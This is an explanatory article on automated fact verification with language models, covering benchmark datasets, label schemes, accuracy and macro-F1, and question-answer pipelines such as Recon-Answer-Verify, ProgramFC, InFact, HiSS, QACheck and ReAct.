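# Multi-step fact verification with language models: asking questions, answering them and reaching a verdict

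## What does it mean to verify a claim with a language model?

Fact verification is the task of judging whether a body of text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Journalists at fact-checking organisations do this by hand. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) estimate that a professional needs between 15 minutes and a day to check one statement. Researchers have worked on automating the task since the mid-2010s, at first with small purpose-built classifiers and now mostly with large language models, which are general-purpose programs that generate text and can follow written instructions.

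The *claim* is the statement to check. The *evidence* is the text that the system may use to check it: a Wikipedia sentence, a table cell, a news report, a web page. The *verdict*, or label, is the category that the system assigns to the claim from a fixed list. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, put the task in one line. Given a claim C, evidence E and a set of permitted labels G, the system returns

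y* = argmax P(y | C, E), with y ranging over G,

which is the most probable label given that claim and that evidence. The dependence on E matters. A verdict describes how a claim stands to one body of text, and a claim can be false in the world even though the text supports it. For this reason Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, chose the labels "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false".

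### Two routes from claim to verdict

One claim in the FEVER dataset is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. Verifying it requires combining two Wikipedia sentences, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that describes Los Angeles County as the country's most populous.

*Direct classification* uses one model call, in which the model reads the claim, with or without evidence, and returns a verdict. Shukla and colleagues used this method as a baseline, with a prompt containing an instruction that lists the permitted labels, followed by the claim, the evidence and an empty slot for the label. For the riots claim, the whole output is the word "supported". The results can depend heavily on how the instruction is worded. Across seven wordings, the F1 score (explained below) of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, ranged from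 0.29 to 0.52 on one set of political claims.

*Multi-step verification* generates questions about the claim, answers them from the evidence and derives the verdict from the answers. Here the first question would be "In which county did the riots take place?", with the answer Los Angeles County. The second would be "Is Los Angeles County the most populous county in the United States?", with the answer yes. The system then concludes that the evidence supports the claim. Splitting a claim into parts that a system can check separately is called *decomposition*. The first question is an *inquiry question*, used to find a missing person, place, date or relation. The second is a *verification question*, used to check one complete fact with a yes or a no. The system could not word the second question this way until it had answered the first.

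When multi-step verification gives a wrong verdict, a reader can check the answers to find the wrong one, which isn't possible with a label alone. However, it takes several model calls instead of one, and an early wrong answer can cause errors in all the later steps. A single call that writes out some reasoning before its label still counts as direct classification if it has no separate question and answer steps.

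### The datasets

Testing either method requires claims with known verdicts. Four of the datasets that recur in this literature consist of claims written from Wikipedia for this purpose.

- **FEVER** has 185,445 claims. Annotators received a Wikipedia sentence, wrote a claim from it and then altered the claim, for instance by negating it or swapping a name. Other annotators labelled the results against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. Only about 12% of the claims needed evidence from more than one page.
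- **FEVER 2.0** came out of a contest. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, invited teams to write claims that would make existing FEVER systems fail, under the same labels and with the same Wikipedia evidence. One team turned dates into sums, so that "in 2001" became "4 years before 2005". Every system lost score.
- **HoVer** targets long chains. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HoVer*, had crowdworkers turn question-answer pairs from an older dataset into claims and then replace names with descriptions from further pages, so that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier became the 1997 rookie of the year in his series. Each replacement adds a "hop", one more page that the checker must link in. The dataset has about 26,000 such *multi-hop claims*, which need two to four pages each.
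- **FEVEROUS** adds tables. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, collected 87,026 annotator-written claims whose evidence is Wikipedia sentences, table cells or both. Some later work, such as *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (2024), keeps only the claims that rest on plain text.

The other three datasets use claims that really circulated and had already been checked by journalists. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022) built two of them in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*. **LIAR-RAW** holds 12,590 claims from PolitiFact, an American site that rates political statements and viral posts, and **RAWFC** holds 2,012 from Snopes, a site best known for investigating rumours. For each claim, both datasets provide as evidence up to 30 raw reports found by keyword search, including press coverage, blogs and user comments. Some of these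 reports are unreliable.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is the most careful of the three about evidence. It contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators rebuilt each fact-check as questions and answers, with an average of 2.6 questions per claim, using web sources dated before the claim. A second annotator then had to reach the same verdict from the question-answer pairs alone. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated the work, and after a second disagreement the claim was discarded. The dataset also includes a *knowledge store* of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim for systems that search offline.

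### The labels

FEVER labels each claim as supported, refuted or *not enough information*, which means that the evidence does not settle the claim. Choosing the third label is called *abstaining*. The boundary between refuted and not enough information depends on the annotation guidelines. Suppose a claim says that Shakira is Canadian and the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer. Under FEVER's guidelines, the label is not enough information, because she could hold two citizenships. Aly and colleagues found this verdict unnatural, so for FEVEROUS they told annotators to ask themselves whether the claim would have misled them. Under these guidelines, the same claim and evidence are labelled refuted.

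Jiang and colleagues gave HoVer two labels, supported and not supported, because refuted claims were hard to separate from claims with too little evidence. "Not supported" covers both. One of their examples is the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, paired with evidence about a 2010 film by the English director Christopher Nolan. The evidence clashes with the claim, but Bale could have made a second film that year. When another annotator relabelled 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched under three categories, compared with 90% under two. FEVEROUS began with three labels, with about 5% of its claims marked as not enough information, but Shukla and colleagues also treat it as a two-way dataset. Using two labels makes annotation more consistent but removes the option of abstaining.

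AVeriTeC adds a fourth label, *conflicting evidence/cherry-picking*, for claims on which sources legitimately disagree and for claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. *FZI-WIM at AVeriTeC Shared Task* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2024) reproduces an example in which the claim is that Donald Trump kept his promises to voters. According to the answers, he made more than 280 promises in the 2016 campaign and kept a few of them. The annotator chose the fourth label, reasoning that the claim does not specify that he kept them all.

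PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale, which *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) lists as true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false and pants on fire. Other datasets use "mostly false" instead of "barely true". A half-true statement is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context, while a mostly false one has an element of truth but ignores critical facts. Shukla and colleagues merge pants on fire into false and use the resulting five labels for both LIAR-RAW and their own Politi-Fact-Only, a set of PolitiFact claims with the fact-checkers' commentary removed from the evidence. RAWFC has three labels: true, half and false.

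### What the system may read

The same claims can make an easy or a hard test depending on the evidence that comes with them. In the *no-evidence* condition the system sees the claim alone and must rely on what its model absorbed in training, or on wording that happens to correlate with the label. In the *gold-evidence* condition it receives the evidence that the dataset's annotators supplied, so it need not search. In the third condition it must do its own *retrieval*, that is, find passages in a document collection or on the web. The papers that introduced three of the datasets ran their baselines under more than one condition:

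| Dataset and measure | No evidence | Evidence the system found | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, accuracy | not reported | 52.1% | 80.8% |
| HoVer, accuracy | 63.7% | 73.7% | 81.2% |
| AVeriTeC, macro-F1 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.49 |

All three baselines reach their verdicts with small classifiers that predate today's language models, so the scores themselves are of historical interest and only the gaps between columns matter now. The 0.23 average that Schlichtkrull and colleagues print looks like a mistake, because the four per-label scores next to it average 0.34, but the order of the columns is the same either way. In HoVer's first column, the classifier reached 63.7% without reading any evidence, whereas guessing would earn 50% because the two labels are evenly balanced.

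Larger models have not closed the accuracy gap between retrieved and gold evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) used four datasets to test a range of systems, including Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which were two years old by then. Replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points.

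A difference of that size can be larger than any difference between methods. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, labels 53.2% of AVeriTeC claims correctly with no evidence. InFact, a question-based pipeline with the same GPT-4o as its *backbone* (the language model that a pipeline runs on), gets 72.4%. InFact both asks questions and reads the knowledge store, so we can't tell from these two results how much of the 19-point gain comes from each.

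Even when two systems are tested under the same condition, comparing their scores can mislead if they use different language models. Shukla and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.39 for their multi-step system on AVeriTeC without evidence, against 0.17 for the dataset's baseline. But Schlichtkrull and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, also report 0.39 for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, without search.

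The meaning of "gold" also varies between datasets. For HoVer, it is the Wikipedia sentences that annotators marked. For LIAR-RAW and RAWFC, Shukla and colleagues used the explanations that came with the fact-checks. These explanations can already contain the fact-checker's conclusion, a fault known as *leakage*.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

*Accuracy* is the share of claims that receive the right verdict. It is misleading when one label dominates. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested on 100 AVeriTeC claims, of which 66 were labelled refuted, 21 supported, 7 not enough information and 6 conflicting. A system that always answers "refuted" would have an accuracy of 66% on these claims.

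*Macro-F1* makes this visible. For each label, precision is the share of claims given that label that actually have it, and recall is the share of claims with that label that the system labeled correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For "refuted", precision is 66/100 and recall is 66/66, so F1 is about 0.80. The system gets no claims right under the other three labels, so each has an F1 of 0. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the four F1 scores, (0.80 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.20.

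The system that Pavlíček and colleagues ran on these claims, built on a small 9-billion-parameter model, had an accuracy of 65.0%, one point below the constant answer. It looks useless by that measure, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall for each verdict, was 57.6%, compared with 25% for the constant answer. Class imbalance affects published comparisons too. In AVeriTeC's development set, 61% of the claims are refuted, because journalists tend to pick false claims to check, so GPT-4o's 53.2% accuracy without evidence is worse than answering "refuted" every time.

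Class counts for each dataset give the accuracy that a constant answer would earn:

| Dataset | Number of labels | Commonest label | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer (development set) | 2 | even split | 50% |
| FEVER (development set) | 3 | even split | 33% |
| FEVEROUS | 3 | supported | 56% |
| RAWFC | 3 | true | 35% |
| AVeriTeC (development set) | 4 | refuted | 61% |
| LIAR-RAW, original scale | 6 | half true | 21% |
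| LIAR-RAW, pants on fire merged into false | 5 | false | 28% |

The macro-F1 of a system that always gives the same answer also varies between datasets. With 66 refuted claims and 34 supported ones, a system that always answers "refuted" would score 0.40 instead of 0.20, because there are fewer labels to miss. A macro-F1 of 0.40 is therefore no better than a constant answer on that two-label set, but it would be respectable on a five-label political one.

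### From briefs for people to prompts for models

Question-based checking began as a way to help human fact-checkers. Fan and colleagues had crowdworkers read finished fact-checks of 6,897 claims and write the questions that a professional must have answered, then trained a model to generate such questions and draft answers from the web. Crowdworkers who received these "QABriefs" were 10% more accurate than those with only a search bar, and volunteer fact-checkers worked about 20% faster. Two years later Chen and colleagues published ClaimDecomp, a set of yes-or-no questions for 1,200 complex PolitiFact claims. The questions cover what a claim implies as well as what it states, and the paper showed that the answers could be combined to estimate the verdict. AVeriTeC then made question-answer pairs the format of the evidence. From 2023 researchers turned to prompting, in which written instructions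 and examples guide a general model without training on annotated questions. Shukla and colleagues describe two such methods, both of which ran on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI. ProgramFC, by Pan and colleagues, has the model write the checking steps as a small program whose true-or-false result is the verdict, so the method can give only two labels. HiSS, by Zhang and Gao, has the model split a claim into parts and generate questions for each, guided by worked examples from politics.

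## How does the loop of questions, answers and verdict work?

Shukla and colleagues built Recon-Answer-Verify (RAV) partly in response to ProgramFC, which uses two labels, and HiSS, which runs the whole procedure through a single prompt. RAV uses one language model in three roles. The *question agent* asks about the claim, the *answer agent* answers from the evidence, and the *verdict agent* assigns the label. Each role has its own prompt and model calls. Only the *history*, a list of the questions so far with their answers, builds up between calls.

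### The algorithm

RAV takes a claim, the evidence for it and a list of permitted labels. It then goes through these steps:

1. Start with an empty history.
2. Give the question agent the claim and the history. It returns a short written reasoning, then either one new question or a stop signal.
3. If it returned the stop signal, go to step 6.
4. Give the answer agent the question and the evidence. It returns a short answer.
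5. Add the question and its answer to the history and go back to step 2.
6. Give the verdict agent the claim and the history. It returns a written reasoning and the label.

The loop also ends after ten questions, even if the question agent hasn't sent the stop signal. Only step 4 uses the evidence. RAV doesn't search for evidence itself, and Shukla and colleagues gave it gold evidence in nearly all their experiments.

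Verifying a claim with n questions takes 2n + 2 model calls. The question agent makes n + 1, the last of which returns only the stop signal, the answer agent makes n, and the verdict agent makes one. HoVer claims took four to six questions on average, depending on the number of hops, so a typical HoVer claim takes 10 to 14 calls, while direct classification takes one.

The question agent's prompt contains the list of permitted labels, eight worked examples and a set of rules. Each question must test a single aspect of the claim, use only names and facts from the claim or from earlier questions and answers, and repeat names in full instead of using pronouns. In one worked example, the claim mentions an unnamed teacher of the artist Ossian Elgström, and the sample question asks who Elgström studied with.

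The answer agent gets no worked examples. Its prompt instructs it to rely strictly on the supplied text, answer in under ten words, and reply that it can't answer if the text doesn't settle the question. The prompt also tells it to work out which aspect of the claim the question tests, but the template has slots only for the question and the evidence, so the agent has to infer the claim from the question.

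The verdict agent's prompt also has eight worked examples. In one, the claim is that Angela Merkel was Chancellor of Germany for over 15 years. The history gives her start in 2005 and her successor's name, and confirms that she served until 2021. The model output adds up the years and ends with the label "true".

### One claim from start to finish

The paper's main example is the two-part claim that *The Shame of the Cities* exposed organised crime in Minneapolis and that its author died before the author of *L'Opoponax*. The evidence consists of three passages, one each on the journalist Lincoln Steffens (1866–1936), the French novelist Monique Wittig (1935–2003) and crime in Minneapolis.

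The question agent starts with an empty history and determines that it must first identify the author, so it generates a question about who wrote the two books. The answer agent finds both names in the passages and returns "Lincoln Steffens and Monique Wittig".

The question agent now has both names, so it asks when Steffens and Wittig died. The answer is 9 August 1936 for Steffens and 3 January 2003 for Wittig. Its next reasoning step finds that these dates settle the order of the deaths but that the part about Minneapolis is still unconfirmed. It asks whether *The Shame of the Cities* exposed organised crime there, and the answer is yes. The question agent then stops. The verdict agent receives the claim and three question-answer pairs, reasons that 1936 comes before 2003, and returns "supports". The run takes eight calls.

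None of the questions covered whether Steffens died before Wittig. The question agent and then the verdict agent made that comparison in their reasoning. A reader would therefore have to check the verdict agent's reasoning, as well as the answers, to find a mistake in the comparison. The model also did not fully follow its rules, since two of the three questions were about two people at once.

The question agent's reasoning mentions Monique Wittig before the agent has asked anything, although the claim gives only the title of her novel. A step later, the agent calls Steffens "Lincoln Joseph Steffens", although the answer left out his middle name. The model most likely knew both authors from its training. If so, withholding the evidence from the question agent doesn't stop it from using outside knowledge. That does no harm here, but a wrong memory could lead it to ask the wrong questions,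 and the model would have no such help with obscure people.

### What the separation gains and loses

Shukla and colleagues argue that separating the roles lets developers test and improve each stage independently and trace a wrong verdict to the stage that caused it.

**The question agent never reads the evidence.** Shukla and colleagues argue that this lets one prompt work for any subject. It also keeps the input short, because the evidence for a claim in Politi-Fact-Only averages 741 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a history of a few questions is much shorter. However, a detail in the evidence can't prompt a new question unless an answer mentions it.

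RAV wrongly returned "refutes" for the claim that George Brown began his leadership of Canada's Liberal Party on 1 July 1867 although he did not officially hold the title. According to the evidence, people widely saw Brown as the Liberals' leader in the 1867 election, but the party officially had no leader until 1873. The question agent asked whether Brown officially held the title on that date and whether he began his leadership on that date, and both answers were no. It then stopped without asking whether Brown led the party informally. Neither answer mentioned that people widely saw him as leader, which would have suggested that question.

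In another case the claim is that the video-game player BurNIng won 19 awards in 2010–2011. The evidence lists ten championships for his team in 2010 and nine in 2011. When the question agent asked about the 19 awards, the answer agent replied that the text did not specify how many he had personally won. The question agent then asked for his personal total and got the same reply. It could have asked about each year separately if it had read the evidence, but it had seen only the answer agent's replies.

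The paper may directly test this restriction. Its table of RAV variants has a row marked with an E, which the paper doesn't explain. If E stands for a question agent that also reads the evidence, access to the evidence had mixed effects. With Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 open model, macro-F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.35 on LIAR-RAW and slightly on RAWFC, but fell by 0.02 to 0.03 on FEVEROUS and HoVer. With phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, it rose on LIAR-RAW but fell from 0.68 to 0.53 on RAWFC.

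**The answer agent never receives the claim or the history.** This should make it less likely to read the claim into the evidence. It helps less with verification questions, because a yes-or-no question repeats most of the claim's wording. The drawback is that every question must make sense on its own, which is why pronouns are banned. The ten-word limit also removes qualifications such as "widely seen as", which often determine which of two neighbouring labels on a graded scale applies.

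The verdict agent does not receive the evidence, so a reader can trace the label back to a handful of short answers. A fact-checker's conclusion in the evidence can influence the verdict only if an answer repeats it. This may be why RAV's scores fell less than the baselines' when annotators removed such commentary. But the verdict agent cannot detect that an answer is wrong or that the questions and answers missed a relevant passage.

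The George Brown case also shows that it can be hard to trace an error to one stage. Shukla and colleagues blame the question agent for oversimplifying the claim. But the verdict agent also made a mistake when it counted the answer that Brown did not officially hold the title as evidence against the claim, since the claim itself says he did not officially hold it.

### Does it help to write out the reasoning?

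In RAV, the question agent and the verdict agent each write a few sentences of reasoning before their output. Shukla and colleagues tested whether this reasoning helps by running the pipeline with and without it on three datasets. The scores are macro-F1, and both models date from 2024.

| Dataset | phi-4, without | phi-4, with | Llama-3.1-70B, without | Llama-3.1-70B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
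| FEVEROUS (2 labels) | 0.891 | 0.912 | 0.874 | 0.906 |
| RAWFC (3 labels) | 0.598 | 0.675 | 0.555 | 0.592 |
| Politi-Fact-Only (5 labels) | 0.382 | 0.370 | 0.346 | 0.377 |

Reasoning helped in five of the six comparisons, and the average gain across all six was 0.031. More than a third of the total gain comes from phi-4 on RAWFC. Phi-4 did slightly worse with reasoning on the political claims, but the loss is too small to mean much, since the test set has 300 claims and a change of 0.01 corresponds to roughly three of them.

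The gain for Llama on the political claims is also uncertain. The table lists 0.377 for Llama with reasoning, but the main results in the same paper list 0.416 for what should be the same system on the same data. The gap between these figures is larger than the gain from reasoning. Shukla and colleagues' July 2025 preprint has 0.377 in both places, so they apparently updated one table and not the other. The test also removed reasoning from both agents together, so it can't show which of them benefits.

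An earlier experiment also suggests this. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had PaLM-540B, a very large Google language model, check FEVER claims by searching Wikipedia. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote out its thoughts between searches and 58.9% when it did not.

### Systems that plan all the steps in advance

RAV writes each question after reading the previous answer. Other systems decide on all their questions before they have any answers.

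The best-known is ProgramFC, which Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, designed around a short program in the style of the Python language. Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code, reads the claim and 20 worked examples and writes the program. Its steps can use three functions. *Question* returns an answer, *Verify* returns true or false for a simple statement, and *Predict* combines the results with "and", "or" and "not". For the claim that both James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were born in Canada, the program has four steps:

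1. Verify that James Cameron was born in Canada, and store the result as fact 1.
2. Ask who directed *Interstellar*, and store the answer.
3. Verify that the person in the stored answer was born in Canada, and store the result as fact 2.
4. Predict "fact 1 and fact 2".

A different model, Google's FLAN-T5, answers the questions and performs the checks. When it returns "Christopher Nolan" in step 2, the program inserts the name into step 3. Later steps can use earlier answers, but no answer can change the plan. When the system has to find its own evidence, it runs a separate search for each step. This helps with long chains, because the system can't search for Nolan's birthplace until step 2 has produced his name. On four-hop HoVer claims, searching step by step found 37.1% more of the relevant paragraphs than a single search with the whole claim.

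ProgramFC has no verdict agent, because the logical expression gives the verdict. This makes the last step fully transparent but skews errors towards one label. Suppose a claim needs four checks joined by "and", and each check is right 90% of the time independently of the others. A true claim passes all four only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, so the system would wrongly refute about 34% of true claims. It would wrongly support a claim with one false part only if that check went wrong and the other three went right, which happens about 7% of the time. ProgramFC reduces errors by generating five programs and taking the majority verdict, but this can't help if FLAN-T5 gives the same wrong answer in each.

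When claims need more steps to check, more of the errors come from the program itself. Pan and colleagues examined 300 HoVer claims that ProgramFC had judged wrongly. The program was faulty for 29% of the two-hop claims, and for the rest it was sound but a step returned the wrong result. For the four-hop claims, the program was faulty in 77% of cases. Codex also struggled with claims whose wording doesn't reveal the steps needed to check them. To check that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop, a program needs questions about when he lived and when the laptop was invented, but the claim mentions neither date.

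*Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) combines a similar logical rule with web search. The system splits a claim into statements, for example that a sumo wrestler fixed matches and that his career began in 1989. It discards statements of opinion, writes several search queries for each of the rest and drops sources with poor credibility ratings, but it does not generate follow-up questions. If any statement is false, the verdict is "not supported".

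InFact also fixes its questions in advance but leaves the verdict to a model. Rothermel, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *INFACT*, entered it in a contest on AVeriTeC, where it came first of 21 systems. It has six stages:

1. Rewrite the claim with its author and date, so that a phrase such as "recently" has a definite meaning.
2. Write ten questions.
3. For each question, write search queries and fetch the five closest documents for each query from AVeriTeC's knowledge store.
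4. Try to answer the question from each document in turn, and drop the question if none of them helps.
5. Summarise the answers, note what is missing and choose a verdict.
6. Write a justification.

InFact drops unanswered questions, so its verdict stage can't distinguish a question for which the system found no evidence from one it never asked. That difference matters for the label "not enough information". With GPT-4o as the underlying model, checking a claim took about seven searches and cost $0.46.

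Rothermel and colleagues also removed parts of InFact one at a time, which helps separate the effect of the questions from that of the documents. On the development claims, the full system had an accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 52.6% for GPT-4o alone, giving a verdict in one step without evidence. InFact scored 71.8% without the rewriting stage, 71.0% when GPT-4o answered the questions from memory, and 68.8% when the system searched with the claim instead of questions. With GPT-4o, then, removing the questions lowered accuracy more than removing the documents did. This may overstate the value of the questions, because GPT-4o's training data extend into 2023 and probably cover many of the claims in AVeriTeC.

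### Systems that keep everything in one text

HiSS, from Zhang and Gao's *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims* (2023), puts the entire check into one text that the model keeps extending, whereas RAV makes separate calls. The text opens with four complete worked examples, followed by the new claim. The model then splits the claim into smaller claims and writes questions for each one. For the claim that Donald Trump said he loves war, "including with nukes", the smaller claims cover war and nuclear weapons separately, and the questions ask for his exact words and the context in which he said them.

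After each question, the system pauses the model and asks whether it is confident that it can answer. If the model replies "yes", it answers from memory. If it replies "no", the system sends the question to Google, pastes the top result into the text and lets the model continue. When there are no more questions, the model completes a sentence that names the label. Across 200 RAWFC claims, the model wrote 934 questions and answered "yes" for about 690 of them, so the system searched about 1.2 times per claim. Searching for every question raised F1 by only about one point. Never searching lowered it from about 54% to 49.8%. The model was text-davinci-003, from 2022.

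Since the search results stay in the text, a detail in one of them can prompt the next question, which can't happen in RAV. But the model that answers has also read the claim and its own earlier reasoning, so its answers aren't independent. The text also grows with each step. Shukla and colleagues found that RAV and HiSS took about the same time on small batches, but on the largest batch HiSS took about 195 seconds and RAV less than 110.

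*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) goes further and uses a single model call. The prompt contains all the retrieved sources, and the model writes up to ten questions, their answers, a rating for each possible verdict and the final label in one output. This produces the same kind of record as a multi-step system but, like direct classification, needs only one call. However, the answers can't guide further searches, because all retrieval happens before the model writes its first question.

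### Separate checks between the steps

*QACHECK* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) has more separate roles than RAV. It divides the loop among five modules, most of which prompt InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Before each question, a *claim verifier* reads the claim and the history and checks whether it can now settle the claim. If it can't, a question generator writes the next question and a question-answering module answers it. A *validator* then checks whether the new pair adds useful information, and only pairs that pass go into the history. Once the claim verifier can settle the claim, or after five rounds, a *reasoner* returns true or false.

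In RAV, the question agent also decides when to stop, and every question-answer pair goes into the history, including failed ones. QACheck's extra checks keep useless pairs from reaching the reasoner, but they require more calls. If every pair passes, QACheck needs 4n + 2 module calls for n questions, which is 14 for three questions, compared with RAV's eight. The QACheck paper describes no record of rejected questions, so the question generator seems to get the same input after a rejection as before it and could write the same question again.

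By default, QACheck has InstructGPT write a text about each question from what the model learned in training, without searching for sources. A reader module then takes the answer from that text. The "evidence" that QACheck displays next to each answer is therefore generated by the model and doesn't independently confirm the answer. Users can switch to a version that searches Wikipedia.

### Tool-using agents

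In *ReAct*, by Yao and colleagues, the model alternates between writing a thought, issuing a command and receiving the result, with no fixed roles. For FEVER, it has three commands: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with a label. All thoughts, commands and results stay in the model's context, and the model decides what to search for, when to stop and what the verdict is.

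Yao and colleagues read 50 failed runs on a question-answering dataset in which the model both reasoned and searched. They classed 47% of them as reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and commands. In another 23%, the search returned nothing useful. They found no invented facts in these runs, whereas invented facts accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without searching.

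More recent fact-checking systems often extend this design. In *MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026), one agent breaks the claim into simple subject-relation-object statements, and another runs a ReAct loop of up to five steps with tools for searching Wikipedia, Google and scientific papers. The system also saves evidence under the names of the people and things it concerns, and reuses it when a later claim mentions them. This reduces the number of searches, but one bad source can affect several verdicts. In *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026), the agent starts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities linked by relations. If the graph isn't enough to settle the claim, the agent expands it or searches the web.

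Others change the instructions and leave the loop alone. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, started from DEFAME, a ReAct-style fact-checker, and turned the published guidelines of the news agency AFP into a set of reference files on subjects such as judging sources. At each step the agent chooses which files to read. On AVeriTeC, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 open model, from 73.9% to 76.9%. Most of the improvement came from using the files during the search for evidence. General-purpose agents can also do the job: *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, two agent programs that were not designed for fact-checking, on scientific claims after giving them tools to search for papers. (This Codex is OpenAI's current agent, not the older model in ProgramFC.)

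The main designs compare as follows:

| System | What it remembers | Who searches | How it forms the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAV | All question-answer pairs | Nobody; the evidence comes with the claim | A verdict agent reads the claim and the pairs |
| ProgramFC | Stored answers and true-or-false results | Each step, unless it has gold evidence | A logical expression, then a majority of five programs |
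| InFact | Answered questions only | The model writes queries for each question | One prompt over the answers |
| HiSS | The whole text, including search results | Google, if the model isn't confident | The model completes the text with a label |
| QACheck | Pairs that pass the validator | Nobody by default; optionally a Wikipedia search | A separate reasoner, with two labels |
| ReAct | All thoughts, commands and results | The model, through commands | The model finishes with a label |
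| MERMAID | The same as ReAct, plus evidence from earlier claims | The agent, through several tools | The agent answers, or must answer after five steps |

The memory column shows which systems could have handled the George Brown claim differently. HiSS, ReAct and MERMAID keep the retrieved text, so the phrase about Brown being widely seen as leader could have led to another question or search. RAV and QACheck keep only the answers, and InFact and ProgramFC choose their questions before reading any evidence.

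## Which questions should the model ask, and in what order?

Shukla and colleagues define RAV's verification and inquiry questions in terms of a *triple*, a fact made up of two entities and the relation between them. A verification question contains a complete triple, while an inquiry question leaves one part of the triple blank.

In 2011 Florida's governor, Rick Scott, claimed that his state, with nearly 19 million people, was larger than all the states with earlier presidential primaries and caucuses combined. "Does Florida have nearly 19 million people?" is a verification question. "Which states vote before Florida?" is an inquiry question, because the claim refers to these states without naming them. Once the answer agent has returned Iowa, New Hampshire, South Carolina and Nevada, the question agent can ask for each state's population.

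### One fact per question

If a single question covered Scott's whole claim, the answer agent would have to find five population figures, add up four of them, compare the sum with the fifth and reply in under ten words. If the reply were "no", the verdict agent couldn't tell whether Florida had fewer people than Scott said or the other states had more. Shukla and colleagues argue that compound questions cause errors because the facts they need are scattered across the evidence, whereas a question about one fact can usually be answered from one place. This is plausible, but they did not compare single-fact questions with compound ones.

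Running RAV with verification questions only tests whether the question agent needs inquiry questions. Allowing both types gave a higher macro-F1 in 14 of 16 comparisons, by about 0.02 on average. With verification questions alone, the model has to supply any missing name itself. For example, it can ask whether Lincoln Steffens wrote *The Shame of the Cities* only if it already suspects that he did.

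Inquiry questions can take for granted what they are meant to check. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a Bollywood film won the Oscar in 1928. The question "Which Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928?" assumes that there was an Oscar that year and that a Bollywood film won it, but the first ceremony was in 1929. In the paper's method, a model rewrites each question to remove such assumptions: was there an Oscar in 1928, if so did a Bollywood film win it, and if so which one? A reasoning model then reads the questions and the evidence together and returns a verdict.

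Researchers tested removing presuppositions from questions, using 2025 reasoning models on nine combinations of test set and prompt. Adding ordinary questions raised balanced accuracy by an average of 3.0 points over the reasoning model alone. Removing the presuppositions added only another 0.25 points on average, and it lowered the score in two of the nine cases. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from having questions. False presuppositions may be rare in these test sets, which would explain the small gain from removing them.

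### Literal and implied questions

All the questions about Scott's claim come from its wording. Chen and colleagues call such questions *literal*. An *implied* question asks about something that the claim does not say but that its truth depends on. One of their examples is a Facebook post claiming that Nancy Pelosi bought $1.25 million of Tesla shares the day before Joe Biden ordered the whole federal fleet to go electric. A literal question is whether she bought that much stock on that day, and an implied one is whether the purchase was improper insider trading. The post never mentions insider trading, but it would have little point without that implication.

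In a sample of 100 complex PolitiFact claims from their dataset, ClaimDecomp, each claim had about two literal questions and one implied question. Chen and colleagues sorted the implied questions by the knowledge that a person needs to think of them:

- **Domain knowledge (39%).** A claim lists how the stock market moved after three presidents were elected. The implied question is whether Obama's election caused the fall that followed it.
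- **Context (38%).** A claim says that voting by mail leads to thousands of people signing ballots "all over the place". The implied question is whether mail-in ballots carry a greater risk of fraud.
- **Implicit meaning (17%).** The Tesla post belongs here.
- **Statistical rigour (7%).** A claim says that no other country has as many gun deaths as the United States. The implied question is whether the country also has the highest rate.

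Chen and colleagues trained T5-3B, a small pre-chatbot model from Google, to write the questions from the claim. On 50 test claims, it recovered 74% of the literal questions that annotators had written and 18% of the implied ones. When it also received the paragraph in which the fact-checker justified the rating, the figures rose to 95% and 50%. Newer models would probably do better from the claim alone, but this gain came from extra information, not a better model. Chen and colleagues conclude that a system has to alternate between writing questions and finding evidence, because each depends on the other.

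RAV alternates between asking and answering questions, but its question agent may not use outside facts, so it can ask few implied questions. It could ask about the rate of gun deaths only if an earlier answer mentioned rates or the model ignored the rule. The rule keeps invented facts out of the questions, but it also excludes much of what a fact-checker would ask.

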